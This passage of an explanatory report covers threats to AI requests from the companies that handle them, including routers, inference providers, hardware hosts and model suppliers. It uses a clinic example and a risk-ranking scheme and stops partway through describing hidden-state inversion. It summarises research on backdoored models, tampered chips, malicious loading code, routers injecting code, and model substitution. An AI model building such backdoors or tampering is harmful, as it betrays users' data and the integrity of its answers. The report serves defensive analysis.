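# Internal attackers in AI pipelines: protecting data and computation from the companies that handle them

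## Who handles an AI request, and what each party can read or change

When someone sends a question to an AI system over the internet, several companies usually handle it before an answer comes back. One may store the documents that the system looks up, another may pass the question along, others may run the model or own the computers, and another may have trained the model. An internal attacker is a party that abuses its legitimate role in processing the request. Unlike an outsider, it doesn't need to break in, because its role already gives it access to the data or control over the computation.

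The models in this report are large language models, programs that produce text one token at a time. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, defines a token as a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. AI companies often charge by the token. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A large model has billions of them. Inference means running the finished model on new input. Most of the traffic described here goes through an API (application programming interface), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. When a business uses a model through an API, its software sends text to an address and gets text back, without direct access to the model.

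### One question from a clinic

In an invented example, a clinic's doctors use an AI assistant, a program that runs on the clinic's own server. A doctor asks whether patient 4471 can take ibuprofen for back pain. The answer depends on a note from March in the patient's file, which records a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with ibuprofen. The assistant has to find that note, send it to the model and show the doctor the reply. It can also save a draft prescription in the patient's file if the model returns a tool call, which is a structured instruction for a program to carry out.

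A database host stores the file. This is a company that rents out a vector database, which finds texts by meaning. For each note, the clinic's software has computed an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The host stores each note with its embedding. The assistant computes an embedding of the doctor's question and sends it to the host, which returns the five notes whose embeddings are closest. The host therefore holds the notes in readable form, their embeddings, and a record of what the clinic looked up and when. It can also make the answer wrong by leaving out the warfarin note or returning an edited copy, even if the model works correctly.

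The assistant then combines the clinic's standing instructions, the question, the five notes and a description of the available tools into a request. It sends the request to a router, an intermediary that receives requests in readable form and forwards them to another company's model. Customers like routers because one account gives them access to many models, sometimes at a lower price. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that a growing share of traffic from AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks, passes through at least one intermediary.

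*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens inside a router. The router checks the caller's key, chooses one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches the key for that account, forwards the request, relays the answer and records the tokens used. Throughout, it can read the prompt, the tool descriptions and outputs, any passwords in the traffic and the returned tool calls in plain text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a router could also change instructions, pick another model or edit the response. The router also controls the model name and token count that the customer sees, so neither is independent evidence of what happened upstream.

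There may be more than one such intermediary. *AEX* (2026) lists other components that a request can cross, including gateways, software that inserts default settings or policy text, and logging tools. Wu and colleagues observe that when there are several in a row, a bad response may show that something went wrong but not who caused it.

The router sends the request to the inference provider, the company that runs the model. The provider downloaded the model, which another developer had trained and published. It has 70 billion parameters (here, weights). The provider's software cuts the request into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through dozens of layers, and each layer mixes information from other tokens into each list. A token's list at an intermediate layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability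 for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

The provider therefore has the request, the hidden states and the answer on its machines, and it decides which weights to load and what to send back. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes what a dishonest provider could do at this stage. It could serve a cheaper model, such as the plain base model when the customer has paid for an adapted version. It could skip the model for some requests and return a stored answer to a similar earlier question. It could also rewrite or inject responses to steer the customer's decisions. In the clinic's case, a stored reply saying that ibuprofen suits most people with back pain would look normal.

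The provider rents its machines from a hardware host. The clinic has no contract with this company and may not know its name. Yet the request sits unencrypted in the memory of computers that the host administers, and whoever controls the system software underneath the provider's program can ordinarily read or change that memory. It contains the patient notes and the model's weights, which may be a trade secret. Chip suppliers have a related kind of access. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) considers a supplier that builds a hidden malicious circuit into custom accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic. A model that looked harmless on trusted hardware can then misbehave on the tampered chip.

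The model supplier, the organisation that trained the model and released its weights, finished its work months before the doctor typed anything and receives no part of the request. However, it could have trained in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as the name of a particular drug. A release also contains more than weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points to tokenizers, which determine how text splits into tokens; adapters, which are add-on files that can change a model's behaviour without changing its base weights; and code in a model repository that runs when the model loads.

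Code of this sort can expose private data even to an absent supplier. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) studies an organisation that downloads a model and trains it further on its own sensitive records. The organisation controls the training scripts and the data handling, but it has to run the supplier's code to load the model. Hidden logic in that code operates during training, and the supplier later extracts the secrets by querying the finished service. The clinic would run this risk if it had the model trained further on its notes.

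Real arrangements often involve fewer parties than this one. An AI company that serves its own model on its own machines is the supplier, provider and hardware host, and a clinic that buys from it directly does not need a router. The clinic then has fewer parties to judge, but the AI company can do everything the separate parties could.

### Why encrypted connections do not solve this

Every connection in the example would normally use TLS (transport layer security), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. The two computers first agree on secret keys. Anyone intercepting the traffic between them then sees only encrypted data and cannot change it without being detected. TLS protects the data only between those two computers, and the receiver decrypts it on arrival.

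The clinic's request uses three encrypted connections, which link the clinic to the database host, the clinic to the router, and the router to the inference provider. Someone tapping a cable would learn little about the patient. The database host, the router and the provider can each read everything they receive, because each is the intended recipient on one of the connections. The router decrypts what the clinic sent and re-encrypts it for the provider. The hardware host owns the machine where the last connection ends, and the supplier's files were on that machine before the first connection opened.

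TLS works as designed here, but it is designed only to protect the channel between two computers. In 2003 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, described a threat model that assumes the attacker has nearly complete control of the channel and the computers at both ends are secure. Arkko and Farrell (2020), in *Challenges and Changes in the Internet Threat Model*, a draft that has since expired, argued that this model is no longer enough by itself, partly because encryption has protected the channel well enough that attackers turn to easier targets. They also noted that most communication now runs through a third party that is itself an endpoint of the encrypted connection and sees much of the content unencrypted. The 2022 standard for HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references* reproduces, describes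 intermediaries as "no more trustworthy than the people and policies under which they operate" and adds that HTTP cannot fix this.

End-to-end encryption, which messaging apps use between phones, can't protect the clinic's request all the way to the model. A router could in principle forward an encrypted request without reading it, but in practice the router is built to open it. The clinic also can't detect a change from the answer it receives. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the customer and the model. Even if the router forwarded the request encrypted, the provider would need to decrypt it because the model has to compute on the text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's own cloud system for AI, explains that powerful AI hardware needs unencrypted access to the request, which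 rules out end-to-end encryption.

### Attackers who look and attackers who interfere

Security researchers sort internal attackers by what they are willing to do. An honest-but-curious party carries out the computation correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data. It threatens only confidentiality, the guarantee that only the parties entitled to the data learn it. A malicious party may also deviate from the agreed computation in any way, so it threatens both confidentiality and integrity, which is the guarantee that the data, the computation and the result are what they should be.

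Protecting confidentiality does not protect integrity, or vice versa. A router that copies every patient note and forwards each request unchanged violates confidentiality but not integrity. Even if the clinic removes every name and date so that the provider learns nothing about the patient, the provider can still return a wrong answer about ibuprofen.

Much of the research on private inference assumes the milder attacker, one that follows the protocol. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) gives the usual justification, that a cloud provider's business depends on customers' trust, which any detected tampering would destroy, and leaves the fully malicious provider out of its analysis. This reasoning is reasonable for conduct that customers would notice, but much weaker for conduct that is hard to notice, such as serving a slightly worse model. It also depends on the company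 being a single actor with a reputation to lose. A dishonest employee with the right access, or an intruder who has taken over the company's servers, has much the same technical powers without the company's incentive to follow the protocol.

In the technical sense used here, a party is malicious if it deviates from the agreed computation, whatever its motive. A provider that secretly runs a smaller model to save on hardware is therefore malicious, even if it has no interest in patient 4471.

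### What can go wrong for the clinic

One harm is that a party reads the data and keeps or uses it. Wu and colleagues note that a router can store conversations while returning correct responses, so checking the responses would not reveal the storage. Retention need not be secret or improper. OpenRouter, a commercial router, has a setting that excludes providers that may store data, but it allows them by default. A clinic that left that setting unchanged could have patient notes in a provider's storage without anyone having broken a rule.

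A party can also do harm by altering the computation or its result. The router could turn the model's "no" into a "yes", or change the dose in a tool call before the assistant saves the draft prescription. Liu and colleagues found routers that did this in practice, injecting malicious code into what they relayed. Routers also legitimately convert formats, reuse stored responses and switch to a backup model that the customer has accepted, so a difference from the model's original output does not prove an attack.

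The remaining harm is model substitution, in which a party serves a different model from the one advertised, or a degraded version of it. This is also a failure of integrity, but it deserves separate treatment because the answers stay plausible and because the motive is money rather than interest in a particular customer, which makes every customer a possible target. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model of the same family, a model from another family, a variant with different further training, or a quantized copy of the advertised model, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits.

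The saving from quantization is easy to work out. Eight bits make a byte, so the weights of the clinic's 70-billion-parameter model take up

- at 16 bits each: 70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB
- at 4 bits each: 70 billion × ½ byte = 35 GB

If the provider rents accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, the 16-bit version needs two, which leaves 20 GB for conversations in progress. The 4-bit version fits on one and leaves 45 GB, more than twice the room for simultaneous users. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per accelerator, using one fewer saves about $17,500 a year for each running copy of the model, and a busy provider runs many copies.

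Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes it less precise, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values, while 16 bits can distinguish 65,536. If the 16 available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.2. (Real formats also store a scale factor for each small block of weights, so the model takes up a little more than 35 GB.) The rounding errors partly cancel out across billions of weights, and Cai and colleagues describe a quantized model as keeping much of the original's ability while its output probabilities shift slightly. The doctor would probably get the same answer about ibuprofen on most days, so a provider might expect the substitution to go unnoticed.

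Selling a quantized model is legitimate if the seller discloses the quantization, but it is substitution if the customer pays for one version and gets another. OpenRouter's *provider routing* documentation warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. Customers can filter providers by quantization level, from 4 to 32 bits, though "unknown" is also a permitted value. By default, the router also orders providers by price, which tends to reward those that run the model most cheaply.

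Swapping in a smaller model saves even more. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that advertises Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but serves the 70-billion-parameter version. At 16 bits per parameter, this cuts the memory needed from 810 GB to 140 GB and the arithmetic per token to roughly a sixth. They add that a provider may also switch models because the requested one is overloaded. Even then, a customer who isn't told about the switch is no better off.

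The table sets the parties in the clinic's chain against the three harms.

| Party | Reads the data | Alters the computation or answer | Runs a cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database host | Yes: notes, embeddings and the record of searches | Yes, indirectly: it can withhold, edit or forge notes | No, as long as the clinic computes its own embeddings |
| Router | Yes: the whole request and the whole answer, including tool calls and keys | Yes: instructions, notes, answers, tool calls and reported token counts | Yes: it can forward the request to a cheaper model and report the expensive one's name |
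| Inference provider | Yes: the request, the hidden states and the answer | Yes: any part of the computation or the reply | Yes: a smaller, quantized or different model |
| Hardware host | Yes, through the machines' memory, including the weights | Yes, by writing to memory or through tampered chips | Possible but rarely worth its while, since the provider pays for the machines either way |
| Model supplier | Not directly; code shipped with the model may leak data | Yes, in advance: through a backdoor, the tokenizer or the shipped code | No, once the provider has downloaded the weights; yes, if the supplier also runs the model |

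## Deciding which parties to distrust

The clinic can't guard equally against every company in the chain. Protections cost money and slow the answers down, and many of them stop one company while leaving another free to act. The clinic can decide which companies to guard against first by finding out five things about each: what the company can reach, what it would gain from abuse, who could punish it, what the customer could check, and what is on record about it or its line of business.

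### How to rank the parties

The clinic begins by listing every party, including those it has no contract with. It may have to ask each company which other companies it uses. It then ranks the parties separately for each harm, because a party that has no use for patient notes may still profit from running a cheaper model.

Access determines which parties are ranked. A party that never receives the notes can't leak them, so a ranking for confidentiality excludes the model supplier unless its code runs somewhere the notes are. Each party with access then gets 0 to 2 points on each of the other four criteria, where more points mean more reason for distrust.

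| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Little to gain | Some use for the data or the saving | Abuse would feed its main business |
| Legal exposure | Named company, under contract, in a court the customer can use | Named company, but the contract or the usable court is missing | Owner unknown or out of reach |
| Checks | The customer can verify the conduct itself | An independent auditor has looked | Neither |
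| Record | Nothing known | Allegations against it, or proven abuse by others in its business | Proven abuse by this party |

The total ranks the parties only roughly. It doesn't measure how much damage each could do, which the clinic has to consider separately.

Four motives matter most. An inference provider can save compute by substituting a cheaper model. A company that trains models wants training data, and real conversations with working professionals are hard to get any other way. Requests from AI agents often contain passwords and API keys, which a thief with access to the pipeline can use or sell the same day. The fourth is state compulsion, where a court or security service orders a company to hand over data, even if the company has no motive of its own. A party with a low motive score should stay on the list at a lower priority, because it could still have a dishonest employee or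 an intruder.

### User conversations that ended up at a competitor

The most detailed public allegations against named companies come from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. They concern distillation, the common and legitimate technique of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg in an interview that the company also uses distillation on its own models, according to the Taiwanese news article *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

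Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) describes covert, industrial-scale distillation campaigns conducted without the company's permission, which it calls illicit. Anthropic attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese AI developers. The developers could not buy access openly, so according to Anthropic they used proxy services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys.

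Much of this traffic did not involve anyone's customers. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. It attributes another 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days to Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi passed on their users' conversations, but does not allege this of Alibaba or Zhipu.

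According to Anthropic, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed Claude's answers to people who thought they were using Kimi. Most of the requests went to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of them apparently in Singapore and Japan. That is about 56 requests per account over the ten days, which an ordinary user could easily send. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

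DeepSeek was more selective. A coding tool sends a programmer's code to a model and carries out the changes the model proposes, and programmers can choose which model it uses. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek searched incoming requests for strings that identified people using Claude Code, OpenCode and similar tools, then forwarded requests from some of these users to Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how many requests were forwarded this way. Its figure of 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July covers everything it attributes to DeepSeek.

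Xiaomi, by contrast, answered its users with its own MiMo models. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved the full conversations and later replayed them through Claude to produce training data, in more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts in March and April. Xiaomi had launched one MiMo model with a free trial, which it then extended, and most of the replaying began as the trial was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi ran the trial to attract developers whose sessions it could use.

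The forwarded text included material that its owners would never have sent to an American company. Anthropic lists, among others:

- a Kimi user, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one tracked person was behaving abnormally
- an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several Chinese firms
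- an employee of a Chinese technology company who gave DeepSeek the specifications, organisation and aims of a flagship AI programme
- an IT operator whose requests to DeepSeek exposed working credentials for a Russian government database
- engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police, with a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records

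The sessions Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic found no indication that the sessions included Americans' data. The users may have chosen a reputable router, but it could not control what the provider behind it kept.

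The direction of the alleged substitution matters for the ranking. A provider that wants to save compute replaces a model with one that needs less of it. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did the reverse, so a customer testing for poor answers would have found no problem. Xiaomi fits the definition of an honest-but-curious party. It ran the model it advertised, and its users had no wrong answers to notice.

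### How far to believe the allegations

Anthropic could directly see the number of requests that reached its servers, the accounts they came from and their text. It had to infer who controlled accounts that were built to hide their owners and what appeared on a Kimi user's screen, and it published too little evidence for an outsider to repeat those inferences. In principle, a dishonest reseller that advertised Kimi but secretly used stolen Claude accounts could have produced some of the same traffic. That would not explain why Moonshot had the saved exchanges in its training pipeline, but that claim also relies on Anthropic's word.

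Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and customers who leave Kimi might well move to Claude. But it makes several distinctions that weaken its case. For example, it clears Xiaomi of serving Claude's answers and admits that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told customers about the forwarding. That admission is in tension with its statement that the state company's engineer had no way of knowing.

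At least one press account claims more than Anthropic does. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) describes more than 23 million exchanges from Moonshot as user inputs. Anthropic gives that number as the total for all of Moonshot's alleged distillation from May to July. It does not say how many of those exchanges were forwarded customer requests, which it counts only for the one ten-day period. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Reuters, 2026) presents the whole matter as an allegation.

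The White House alleged in July that Moonshot had improperly used an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). The allegation supports the claim that Moonshot distilled Claude, but it doesn't cover whether Moonshot forwarded its users' requests. Anthropic remains the only direct source for that claim.

The accused companies have said little. 林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. Neither 林 nor Reuters includes a reply from Xiaomi, MiniMax or SenseTime. After an earlier round of accusations in February, TechInformed noted that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly by the time it published.

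China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the American government's accusations about distillation. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that they have no basis in fact or law. In an earlier statement, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* translates, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Neither statement addresses users' data.

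A different part of the Chinese government apparently took the data question seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration of China was investigating both companies. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, points out that Alibaba's much larger campaign was not the focus, which is consistent with the regulator caring more about leaked data than about distillation. Dellinger suggests instead that Beijing wanted to show good faith before a summit with President Trump. The regulator does not appear to have published any findings.

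This evidence falls well short of proof, but a customer doesn't need proof to choose a provider. The allegations concern services the companies run themselves. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish weights, so a clinic that likes one of their models can have another company run it, or run it on its own machines after the vetting that any outside model needs. Since the accused services are easy to avoid, one point for "record" seems about right.

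### Resellers and what pays for their discounts

Routers range from established companies to anonymous resellers of American models. These resellers, known in Chinese as "transfer stations", mostly serve customers in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six such businesses in one Beijing office building. They advertise on ordinary shopping and messaging platforms, take payment in yuan and forward requests through accounts registered abroad.

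The relay market is large. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and later more than 80,000. They were on 457 networks, which makes them hard to block. Most ran one of two free programs by the same developer, and the newer one can bill each user and audit prompts. Seventeen relays uploaded 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they downloaded. Team Cymru thought this could indicate large-scale automated querying, but it couldn't read the traffic. Coding tools also upload far more than they download, because they resend the conversation at every step.

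The prices are hard to explain by efficient management. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package that offered $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan. At about 7 yuan to the dollar:

- price: 425 ÷ 7 ≈ $61
- share of the official price: 61 ÷ 3,333 ≈ 1.8%

(Lenhard's conversion, 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, looks like a mistake, because the package costs about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage.) The ten cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard ranks had median discounts of 94% to 98%.

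Someone else has to bear the cost. Lenhard describes a supply chain in which merchants sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Pool operators combine hundreds of accounts behind one address and replace any that the AI company blocks, and relays sell access to the pool. The accounts may run on free trial credits, stolen cards, or cards whose owners cancel the payment after using the service. Some operators route traffic through the customer support chatbots of other companies, which pay for the model without knowing whom they are serving. Anthropic also names API keys stolen from legitimate customers as a source of access. If the clinic's own requests contain a key, a business like this could use it to serve other customers.

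Proxy operators can also make money from their customers' conversations. According to Anthropic, they often save exchanges without users' knowledge and sell them to AI developers, and SenseTime's training data included transcripts bought from such vendors. Lenhard quotes forum posts that put the trade in data for distillation at billions of yuan, but these are anonymous boasts and give little idea of its real size. A reseller can also save money by sending requests to a cheaper model, which researchers have tested for in an audit of shadow APIs, or tamper with answers, as Liu and colleagues found in their study of 428 routers.

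In one alleged case, an AI developer owned the reseller. Anthropic says that MiniMax, a Chinese company with its own models, set up a proxy service through a shell company that does not disclose the connection. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax runs it to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, though a company could also run such a service just to profit from resale. Anthropic doesn't show how it traced the owner, and it doesn't name the service, so customers can't check whether they are using it.

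The case shows why anyone using the ranking has to know who owns a router before scoring its motive. A router with no models of its own would get 1 point for motive, or 2 if a company that trains models owned it, and its website may not disclose the owner.

### What contracts change

A contract with a known company lowers the company's score for legal exposure because the customer has someone to sue, and a firm with assets and a reputation has reason to keep its promises. The relevant clauses cover data retention, subcontractors and audits.

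Retention terms limit what a company may store. In 2025 OpenAI kept API traffic for up to 30 days by default to look for abuse, and let approved customers choose zero retention, under which it did not log their requests and answers. If the company keeps its word, a later intruder finds no archive to steal. However, the text must still be in memory while the model runs, and the clause binds only the company that signed it, so a routing company's promise to store nothing does not prevent the model provider it uses from storing the text.

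Providers also have reasons to resist zero retention. Anthropic says state-linked researchers hid biological work with possible weapons uses partly by abusing zero retention, and argues that some retention is necessary to spot misuse. Similarly, Anthropic could describe the examples from Kimi and DeepSeek users only because it had been able to read what those users typed.

A list of subprocessors names the subcontractors that will handle the data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to bring in another processor. If the authorisation is general, the company has to announce changes so that the customer can object. Such a list helps the clinic find the hardware host whose name it didn't know, but it is reliable only if the company is honest. If Moonshot was reaching Claude through 5,380 fraudulent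 accounts, it could hardly have listed Anthropic publicly.

The same regulation requires the contract to allow audits. Large customers can sometimes inspect a provider themselves. Smaller ones usually get a report from an outside auditor, who examines the systems the provider has declared and tests samples of its controls over some months. An auditor could easily miss the conduct alleged against DeepSeek, because a test request from a simple script would lack the strings that marked a coding tool, and DeepSeek's own model would answer it as promised.

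A customer can't tell from correct answers whether a company has kept a copy of its data, and it has no access to the provider's disks. It can plant a fake password in the data and watch for someone trying it. That may catch a thief who uses credentials, but it won't detect a company that only trains a model on the text. Anthropic thought the alleged practices probably broke the labs' own terms of service, so promises were already in place. The users didn't discover the breach. It became public because the data reached a competitor that inspected its traffic and had an interest in publishing what it found.

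### When a court or government overrides the promise

A court can order a provider to keep data that it promised to delete, even if the provider intends to honor the promise. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan, and argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those of chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's policy had been to remove such chats within 30 days. The district judge rejected OpenAI's objection to the order in June.

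The order applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT and to ordinary API traffic. OpenAI told users that the order did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero-retention terms. In October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve chats, and OpenAI resumed deleting new ones, effective September 26. It still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving chats from accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute in the same case, Wang ordered OpenAI in November to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

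For more than four months, a promise to delete data later was less reliable than it seemed, while an agreement not to store it remained in effect. If the clinic can get only one concession on retention, it should ask for zero retention rather than faster deletion.

The preservation order was public, but American law also lets courts forbid a provider to tell a customer about a demand for the customer's data. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges companies to support state intelligence work. There is little public evidence about particular companies. Fortune (2025) reported researchers' findings that code on DeepSeek's login page could send some login information to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. This shows a possible route, not an actual transfer. A US State Department official alleged that DeepSeek shares user information with China's surveillance apparatus, according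 to Capital Brief, but the allegation came without published evidence and from a government that is a rival of China's. Whether or not it is true, every provider answers to some state. A customer can choose which state, and a clinic would normally prefer one whose courts it can use.

### The clinic's ranking

The table applies the scheme to one harm, a party reading patient notes and keeping or using them. In its scenario, the database host and the established router have signed contracts with the clinic, and outside auditors have examined every company except the two in the top rows. The clinic would use only one of the listed routers and one of the providers.

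| Party | Motive | Legal exposure | Checks | Record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-price reseller, owner unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Foreign AI developer accused of forwarding requests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Established router | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Provider that only runs other companies' models, with no direct contract | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hardware host | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
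| Database host | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The clinic can avoid the parties in the top two rows by giving up a discount or changing provider. It could also buy directly from the provider, which removes the router and lowers the provider's total to 2. The database host ranks last but holds every patient's notes, while the router sees five at a time. A small chance of abuse by the host may still justify more protection than a larger chance elsewhere.

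The ranking changes for model substitution. It no longer includes the database host, and the provider's motive score rises to 2. A contract that forbids substitution is no easier to enforce than one that forbids copying, unless the clinic can find out which model produced the answer.

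## Removing or disguising private data before it is sent

A contract can forbid a company from copying a clinic's patient notes, but the clinic is unlikely to notice if the company copies them anyway. The clinic relies less on promises if the company never receives the notes in readable form. It can run a model on its own machines, remove identifying details from each request, or do the first part of the model's computation itself and send only the resulting numbers. These measures protect confidentiality but not integrity.

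### Running a model locally

Sending nothing is the surest protection. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. If the clinic runs such a model itself, the router, the inference provider and the hardware host no longer receive its data. The database host still holds the notes unless the clinic moves them too, and the clinic still has to vet the model supplier's files.

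The clinic may get worse answers from a smaller model. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for unprotected models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, with 671 billion parameters, got 91.7% right. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 got 87.6%, and the older Llama 3 with 8 billion got 65.9%. A recent small model therefore scores about four points lower than the large one, and probably a little lower still at 4 bits. Short exam questions may understate the gap, because the clinic's assistant has to find one line about warfarin among five notes and fill in a tool call without mistakes. The clinic would need to compare models on its own questions.

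A local model and a large cloud model can also work together. The local model could read the notes, pick out the warfarin prescription and ask the cloud model only whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. That question contains nothing that identifies a patient. A local model that can pick out the right line can probably answer this question already, so the approach is more useful for harder ones. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *PAPILLON*. It kept answer quality high for 85.5% of queries, but 7.5% of the private details still reached the cloud model. Lin and colleagues point out that the privacy guarantee of a rewritten text is hard to state.

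### Deleting or replacing names

Before sending notes to the large model, the clinic can use software to find names, addresses and record numbers and replace each with a placeholder such as PERSON_1. The clinic keeps a list of what each placeholder stands for and uses it to put the real names back into the answer. Removing the patient's name doesn't affect the answer to the ibuprofen question, because the drug interaction doesn't depend on it.

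Software that removes private details will miss some, such as a misspelled surname or a reference to "the mayor's wife". The facts that remain can also identify someone when combined. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated from the 1990 US census that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together singled out 87% of Americans. Language models have lowered the cost of this kind of inference. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of real Reddit users and asked them to infer attributes such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and anonymising the text beforehand did not reliably prevent correct guesses.

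The more details the software removes, the less useful the model's answer becomes. American health-privacy rules include a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier to remove, including any date more precise than a year. If the software deletes "March" from the note, the model can't determine whether the warfarin prescription is current. Replacing "March" with "two months ago" would hide the calendar date and keep the useful information, but the clinic has to work out a similar substitution for each kind of detail.

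Some researchers have tried to automate the whole process by randomly replacing words with similar ones. Lin and colleagues tested two such methods, SANTEXT and RANTEXT, on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its MMLU score fell from 82% to 51% with SANTEXT and to 38% with RANTEXT, where guessing would give 25%. The provider could still read 63% of the original tokens with SANTEXT and 57% with RANTEXT, because the methods had left them unchanged. Both methods replace far more than names, so the results are weak evidence about careful redaction. They do show that accuracy can suffer when software can't identify the words an answer depends on. For example, it might replace "warfarin" with another drug that has different interactions.

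### Sending hidden states instead of text

In split inference, or collaborative inference, the text stays at the clinic, which runs the model's first few layers on its own machine and sends the hidden states to the provider to run the remaining layers. Volunteer networks such as Petals extend this by splitting a large model across several strangers' computers, each of which runs a block of layers.

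Hidden states look safe to send because they contain no readable text. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, each one is a list of 4,096 numbers. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers generally assumed nobody could recover the text from the deeper layers. Those layers represent abstract features more than particular words, and the usual search methods got stuck on them.

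A count of bits suggests why that assumption was shaky:

- to pick one token out of 128,000: log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits
- to store one hidden state: 4,096 numbers × 16 bits = 65,536 bits

The hidden state therefore has ample room for the token's identity, and nothing in the design forces the model to discard it. Dong and colleagues suspect that the hidden state's constant width across layers is one reason their attacks work. Conventional image classifiers, by contrast, usually get narrower with depth, which removes information.

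The usual form of split inference has a simpler weakness. The provider runs the last layers, so it can read the answer they produce. A reply that begins "Because this patient takes warfarin" reveals private information from the note without any attack. Less explicit answers also leak information. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, trained a system that approximately reconstructs prompts from the answers alone.

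### How an attacker recovers the text

Recovering the input from a model's internal numbers is called inversion. The attacker here is an honest-but-curious provider that has the hidden states the clinic sent. It also has the weights of the first layers, because the clinic uses a published model. It looks for the text x′ that minimizes the distance ‖F(x′) − H‖, where F is those layers and H is the hidden states.

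Trying every possible text would take forever. However, in the models that power chatbots, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore work from left to right:

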